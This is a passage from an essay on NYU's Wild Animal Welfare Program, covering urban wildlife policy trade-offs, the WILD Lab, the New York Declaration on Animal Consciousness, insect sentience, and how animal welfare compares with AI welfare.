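The brief grades its proposals as "recommended" or "to consider", mainly by how likely they are to create conflicts between the interests of different animals. It gives no example of a city that adopted one of these measures and then checked whether animals' lives had improved overall.

### The problem of side effects

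That grading responds to the main objection to the project, which White and colleagues raise themselves. The objection is that researchers cannot yet predict the net effect of most policies on wild animals. Helping a predator may harm its prey, and researchers don't know for certain which animals are sentient, how a change will spread through a food web, or how to add up the results.

The brief uses street lighting as an example. Dimmer lights may prevent birds from colliding with buildings and insects from losing their way. But some birds and bats hunt insects around lamps, so darkness could save the insects while leaving their predators hungrier. White and colleagues therefore put dark-sky rules in the "to consider" group.

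They recommend wildlife crossings with less caution, citing examples such as a bridge in Los Angeles that will let mountain lions and bobcats cross the 101 freeway. The bridge should save some of these animals from being hit by cars, but it will also give them access to new hunting grounds. If the effect on prey is a reason for caution about street lighting, it is also a reason for caution about crossings.

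Bird-safe glass, the proposal with the best evidence, has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a treated window saves an insect-eating bird that lives for another year and eats 100 insects a day, the bird will eat 36,500 more insects. Many of them would have died soon anyway, perhaps more slowly, so the effect on insects could be good or bad. How much this matters depends on whether insects can suffer.

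White and colleagues reply that cities should begin with modest, targeted steps and choose measures that also benefit people and the climate. They recommend that researchers monitor the results so that cities can improve the policies. They add that doing nothing is also risky, because existing roads, buildings and pesticides already harm animals.

The last reply is a good answer to the view that uncertainty favours the status quo. Today's city results from thousands of decisions made without considering animals, so there is no reason to expect it to be the best arrangement for them. But being equally uncertain about the effects of acting and not acting is no reason to act. The case for acting has to rest on an effect that researchers can predict, such as fewer birds hitting a window.

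Shared benefits are a good reason for a city to pay for a measure. A green roof that reduces flooding may be worth its cost even if it does nothing for animals. But a benefit to people is not evidence of a benefit to animals, and sometimes the two conflict. The program's 2023 comment cites a study in which Sophie Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the return of cougars to the eastern United States would avoid $2.13 billion in costs over 30 years by reducing collisions between vehicles and wildlife. Some deer would escape being hit by cars, but cougars would kill others, and the program acknowledges in the comment that predators also harm prey through stress and disrupted feeding.

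Monitoring works only for effects that someone can observe. Volunteers can count dead birds below a building before and after the owner treats the glass, but they can't track the insects that the surviving birds eat. Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, although removing a green roof is easier than removing an animal population that has grown up around a new habitat.

Together, the replies justify measures that prevent a specific injury and probably change little else, such as safer glass and quieter equipment. They are much less convincing for corridors, meadows and other measures that may increase the number of animals. Whether an increase is good depends on whether the animals' lives are worth living, which Horta and Browning disagree about.

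### The WILD Lab

The program set up the WILD Lab in 2025, with the grant from the New York Community Trust, to collect some of the missing evidence. The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program's *Wildlife Inclusive Local Development (WILD) Lab* lists Sebo as principal investigator, Mal Graham as science coordinator, Adalene Minelli as policy coordinator and Audrey Becker as administrator. Minelli co-wrote the federal comment and the policy brief, and Graham, then at Wild Animal Initiative, commented on a draft of the brief.

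The lab uses New York's buildings and public spaces as its case study, combining field research, maps, policy analysis and public events. Its partners include the Guarini Center and NYU's Office of Sustainability. The office could be particularly useful because, as White and colleagues point out, universities can adopt many of the brief's measures on their own property without waiting for a city to pass a law.

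The lab's studies are still in progress and have no results yet. One concerns birds that hit windows, including those that survive. Most collision surveys count dead birds found on the ground, so they miss any bird that flies away with a concussion or a damaged wing. Although a bird that recovers and later breeds is hardly a loss for conservation, a week of pain from its injury still matters for its welfare. A bird that dies slowly out of sight may also suffer more than one that dies quickly on the pavement.

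The mapping project combines data on where animals live in the city with data on conditions that may affect their wellbeing. Such a map could help officials decide where to act first, such as beside a noisy road where many birds live. It would show exposure to a hazard, but researchers would still have to find out how much the animals suffer from it.

The planned study of how birds and insects spend their time comes closest to measuring whole lives. Its nest cameras would record very young birds, whose early deaths are central to the pessimistic case about wild lives. Judging which hours are good or bad is the difficult step, because a camera can show that a chick went six hours without food but not how bad those hours felt.

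The lab is also working on fertility control for rodents. White and colleagues had left pest management for future research and named contraception as one alternative to killing rats and mice. Poison causes suffering directly, while contraception reduces the number of young born, so fewer of them die early. Contraception could also give cities a smaller rat population without killing them. Its side effects are as hard to predict as those of other measures, since the remaining rats may eat better and live longer, while the animals that hunt them may go hungry.

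Conservationists often want the opposite, more births. In 2025 Toni Sims, a researcher at the program, published a paper with Franks, Ryan and Sebo on assisted reproduction in conservation, such as artificial insemination for threatened species. The interests of the species and the individual may conflict within a single procedure, which may produce a new generation but requires a female to go through capture, anaesthesia and pregnancy.

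## How the program connects with the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy

Toni Sims, who worked on the paper about assisted reproduction, also does research for NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The Center, which Sebo also directs, studies which nonhumans matter for their own sakes, concentrating on invertebrates and AI systems. Its work on invertebrates is directly relevant to the wild animal program because nearly all wild animals are invertebrates, and the program's argument about the scale of wild animal suffering depends heavily on whether they can suffer.

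### Two bodies with the same director

The Center began in autumn 2022 as the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, at almost the same time as the wild animal program. In 2024 the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program announced a $6 million endowment. The Navigation Fund gave $5 million, and Polaris Ventures, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures that also works on AI risks, gave $1 million. The program relaunched as a permanent center that autumn.

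The Navigation Fund also supports the wild animal program, but with a grant that will run out. If the Center spends 4% of its endowment a year, a common rate at universities, it will have $240,000 a year indefinitely. That is a little more than Elmore and McAuliffe's estimate of the wild animal program's entire budget.

The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy lists Sofia Fogel as coordinator and Audrey Becker as administrator of both the Center and the program. Sims worked on the urban policy brief and on *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report on how companies should prepare for AI systems that might matter morally. Franks is an affiliate of the Center, as is Katrina Wyman, a law professor who co-wrote the 2023 federal comment.

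The program and the center are still separate bodies with different areas of work. The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda* covers which nonhumans matter, how much they matter, what people owe them, and what this means for institutions. It refers readers interested in practical work on infrastructure to the Wild Animal Welfare Program, among others.

The two bodies often sponsor each other's events. The Center invited Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, to argue that regulators should count benefits to animals, and the wild animal program co-sponsored the talk. According to the Center's summary, Sunstein thinks that agencies have no excuse for leaving animals out, but that turning the benefits into dollars raises serious problems. His position resembles the one in the 2023 comment.

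### The 2024 conference and the New York Declaration

On 19 April 2024, the program and the center co-hosted an NYU conference called *The Emerging Science of Animal Consciousness*. Its panels covered scientific methods, vertebrates, invertebrates and public policy. Franks reviewed the evidence on fishes, Robert Elwood discussed crabs and their relatives, and Lars Chittka discussed insects.

Most of the speakers focused on consciousness, meaning subjective experience of any kind, such as seeing a colour. Sentience, as used so far, is narrower because it requires experiences that feel good or bad. An animal that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be conscious but wouldn't have welfare in the usual sense, so evidence of consciousness alone doesn't show that an animal can suffer.

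Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, spoke on the "marker method", which looks in animals for signs that accompany consciousness in humans. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, had already worked out a detailed version. He thinks it is too early to apply a full theory of consciousness to animals. The best-supported theories rest on experiments with adults who can report what they experience, and such theories don't tell us how much of the human machinery an animal could lack and still be conscious. Birch assumes only that perceiving something consciously makes certain mental tasks easier. His method then has four steps:

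1. Find those tasks in humans. In one, a person hears a tone and, after a gap of a second, feels a puff of air at the eye. People learn to connect the two only if they are aware of both and of the gap. Other candidates are quickly learning that a cue has reversed its meaning and linking information from different senses.
2. Look for the same group of abilities in the animal, such as a bee.
3. Interfere with the animal's perception using techniques that make humans perceive a stimulus unconsciously, such as flashing a second image straight after the first ("masking"). See whether the whole group of abilities disappears while simpler kinds of learning survive.
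4. Compare many species to see whether the abilities tend to evolve together.

Birch compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease. Several together are good evidence, one or two are weak evidence, and no number of them is proof.

At the conference Birch, Sebo and the philosopher Kristin Andrews of York University in Toronto released the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Andrews gives the full text in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. The signatories agree on three points:

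- There is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds.
- There is "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs, insects and their relatives.
- Where that possibility exists, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The 40 initial signatories included the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Anil Seth, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Franks. By February 2025 more than 500 people had signed, according to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*.

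*Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes ten lines of research behind the declaration. In one, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid in their favourite part of a tank. They then avoided that part and came to prefer the place where a local anaesthetic had taken effect. Octopuses injected with salt water did neither. In another, crayfish given electric shocks avoided the bright arms of a maze until researchers gave them a drug that relieves anxiety in humans.

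These results are suggestive but fall well short of Birch's standard. None of the ten examples tests whether masking switches off a whole group of abilities. The closest is an experiment in which Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a light that was sometimes very faint. Activity in one brain region matched what the crows reported rather than whether the light had appeared.

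The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau made the main scientific criticism in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter. Lau argues that the evidence shows flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight, for example, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there and avoid obstacles. Even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. Lau also doubts that there is "wide agreement", because well-known sceptics such as Joseph LeDoux question the evidence even for rodents.

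Birch and his co-authors reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* that one thing can be evidence of another without being identical to it, as fever is evidence of influenza. That answers the charge of confusing behaviour with experience, but Lau is still right that the behaviour might have an unconscious cause. Masking could help distinguish conscious from unconscious causes, because people with blindsight lose some abilities and keep others. Until researchers have done those tests on more species, "realistic possibility" is easier to defend than "strong scientific support". The signatures don't show how wide the agreement is, because the organizers didn't count those who disagreed.

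Some scientists had the same worry on the day. The Hill's *It’s ‘irresponsible’ to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that one told Birch readers might see the declaration as overstating the evidence. Birch answered that it was a fair description of the science and "not a work of advocacy". This reasonably defends the first two points, but the third is a moral judgement, which scientific evidence alone cannot establish.

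Other critics objected for different reasons. Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher at Central European University, thinks that the organizers' concept of consciousness is confused and that the only coherent claim left, that animals have sensations, is too obvious to need a declaration. In *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the animal advocacy group Kimmela asks how much harm people are willing to do to animals to prove that nobody should harm them, which is a fair question given the acid injections and electric shocks.

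*Evaluating animal consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025), published in *Science* the following February, partly addressed this concern. It called for non-invasive methods and for research on experiences other than pain, such as joy. It also advised researchers to choose one kind of experience at a time, identify its markers in humans and then look for those markers in another species. How much a marker counts depends on the context, so the same behaviour may be good evidence in one kind of being and poor evidence in another.

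### Insects

The program and the Center overlap most clearly on insects, which are among the Center's main subjects and make up a large share of the animals the program hopes to help. A bee has about a million neurons, compared with roughly 100 billion in a human. Sceptics say engineers could build a robot that does everything a bee does, and that nobody would think the robot was conscious.

The evidence on the other side includes a 2022 study in which bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls for no reward, and did so more when they were relaxed. Bees also make trade-offs between competing needs, which may require a common measure of good and bad, as pleasure and pain are for us. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue from anatomy that part of the insect brain tracks the animal's movement through its surroundings, as the midbrain does in vertebrates, and that the midbrain is enough for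 consciousness. Birch finds this unconvincing because the human evidence is weak. It comes largely from children born with severe damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and many of them still have some cortex.

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, a 2025 review, describes results from standard tests as strong for mammals and birds but mixed or limited for fishes and insects. But the tests often require long training on tasks unlike anything the animal does in nature, so a failure may reflect the task more than the animal's mind.

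Meghan Barrett, a biologist at Indiana University Indianapolis who founded the Insect Welfare Research Society, gave a talk for the wild animal program in April 2025. She introduced the evidence for insect sentience, the harms that wild insects may face, and ways people could reduce those harms. She thinks new research suggests that some insects may be sentient, especially as adults.

The qualification about adults matters because Horta's pessimistic argument is much weaker for insects if larvae can't feel anything. Pesticides that kill adults could still cause a great deal of suffering.

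### Why a small chance might be enough

Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long set out the reasoning that links the two bodies in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023). They argue that people ought to give moral consideration to any being that has a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being sentient or otherwise morally significant. They treat one chance in a thousand as non-negligible for the sake of argument, and argue that some AI systems will meet this threshold by 2030. The moral premise applies equally to insects, and anyone who accepts the declaration's "realistic possibility" will probably think insects already meet the threshold.

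People already treat other risks this way. A demolition crew that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone was still inside a building would check before demolishing it. But the conclusion is modest, because giving a being some consideration doesn't mean giving it rights or treating its interests as equal to a human's.

To go further and decide *how much* consideration insects should get, many people would multiply the chance of sentience by what is at stake. Suppose that a city's spraying kills 100 million insects a year, that they have one chance in a thousand of being sentient, and that if they are, each suffers a hundredth as much as a bird that dies after hitting a window. The expected harm is:

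100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1,000 bird deaths

If the chance is one in ten, the figure rises to 100,000. If each insect suffers only a hundred-thousandth as much as the bird, the figure falls to one. Nobody knows which of these numbers is closest to the truth.

The figure of 1,000 is also an average, and the actual outcome would almost certainly be different. If insects of this kind are either all sentient or all not, there is a 99.9% chance that the spraying causes no suffering and a 0.1% chance that it causes as much suffering as a million bird deaths.

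### Three objections

A critic may think that the bar is too low, because if one chance in a thousand is enough, plants, fungi, microbes and simple robots might qualify too. Sebo mostly accepts that they might. In *What if the Bar for Moral Standing Is Low?* (2025), he doubts that a being without consciousness can have moral standing, but says that fully allowing for uncertainty may mean including things with only minimal goals or information processing. Some readers will see that as a reason to reject the argument.

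Elsewhere Sebo suggests using different starting assumptions for different purposes. A broad assumption of consciousness may suit ethical theory, while a narrower one may work better in practical ethics because it fits existing evidence and institutions. Under the narrower assumption, a city council wouldn't have to consider bacteria. The bar for assuming consciousness may therefore need to be higher in practice than in theory, but a council would need more than this suggestion to decide where to set it.

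Another objection is that tiny probabilities multiplied by vast numbers can outweigh everything else. In the example above, a quintillion insects with one chance in a *trillion* of being sentient would still count for as much as 10,000 birds. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), he adds that utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, may have to prefer a huge population of insects to a small population of larger animals such as humans. He argues that utilitarians should accept both results in principle but may be able to avoid them to some extent in practice.

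The conclusion is easiest to avoid on practical grounds now, because nobody knows how to improve the lives of a quintillion insects. That will become harder if the kind of research the wild animal program promotes succeeds. A cut-off at one in a thousand would rule out the trillion-to-one case, but a being with one chance in 1,001 would also count for nothing, and it is hard to see why the line should fall exactly there. People who reject the multiplication can still accept Sebo and Long's argument, which requires only that insects get some consideration.

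The remaining objection is that nobody can compare the welfare of such different beings, so the "hundredth as much" in the example has no basis. In a 2023 talk on this problem for the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, the philosopher Bob Fischer argued against using neuron counts to estimate how much pleasure and pain a species can feel. He presented a more complex framework that he had applied to several farmed species. Later that year, Fischer and Sebo argued in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* that comparing animals with AI systems would be even harder, because the two have less in common, but that some responsible comparisons might be possible.

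In a forthcoming chapter, Fischer and Sebo explore how to make decisions without reliable comparisons. They recommend multi-criteria decision analysis, in which officials score each option separately on several criteria. A city choosing between two pesticides might score them on cost, human health, harm to birds and harm to insects. If one is better on every criterion, the city doesn't need to weigh harm to birds against harm to insects. If the cheaper product is worse for insects, officials must still decide how much weight to give insects, though the method helps by making that judgement visible.

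### Where animals and AI systems differ

The argument about small chances applies to both insects and AI systems, but the evidence for the two is very different. Animals share ancestors with us. At the 2024 conference, Anna Wilkinson, who studies reptiles and amphibians, argued that if mammals and birds are conscious, then either consciousness evolved separately in each or their common ancestor had it, in which case reptiles are probably conscious too. No such argument can be made for AI systems, because they don't share this ancestry.

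Behaviour is also better evidence of feeling in animals than in language models. A bee that rolls a ball hasn't learned to do so from descriptions of humans at play. A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, so it may describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Andrews, Birch and Sebo use language models to show how a marker can be good evidence in humans and weak evidence elsewhere.

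Researchers therefore tend to examine the internal workings of AI systems. At a 2023 event for the Center, Patrick Butlin, Long and two co-authors discussed a report that checks AI systems for features drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. According to one such theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. A broadcasting mechanism is easier to look for in a program than in a bee. But this approach relies on the disputed theories that Birch tries to avoid with animals. He points out that if any broadcasting network were enough for consciousness, very simple robots would be conscious.

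People also have more control over AI systems than over wild animals. Companies decide whether to make AI systems, how to design them, and how many to run. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers make systems that provoke emotional reactions suited to their real moral status, so that people don't grieve for a mindless program or ignore one that can suffer. Nobody can redesign wild animals in this way, and they live in unplanned ecosystems where helping one species may starve another.

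In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo, Sims and their co-authors ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue of AI welfare, assess their systems for consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. No company is similarly responsible for the insects in a forest, so the wild animal program has to work through city governments, federal agencies and other researchers.

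Sebo nevertheless wants people to consider animal and AI welfare together, and in 2025 he gave a keynote in New York called "The Case for Integrating Animal and AI Welfare". His book *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues that people should give some consideration to any being, whether animal or AI, that might matter and that their actions might affect. The Center's agenda includes the same questions about both, such as how to weigh the interests of different kinds of beings and whether they should have legal rights.

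A person can accept the argument for insects without accepting it for AI systems. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who signed the declaration, argued in a 2023 talk for the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program that nervous systems are special and that a conscious machine would probably have to be more like a brain than many people think. On that view, a fly may be a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot that can discuss philosophy.

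Linking the causes may also weaken political support for animals. In a 2025 survey of 635 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, Noemi Dreksler, Sebo and colleagues found less support for protecting the welfare of AI systems than for protecting animals or the environment. Donors can have the opposite preference. Good Ventures has resumed considering grants on digital minds but has not announced the same for wild animals.
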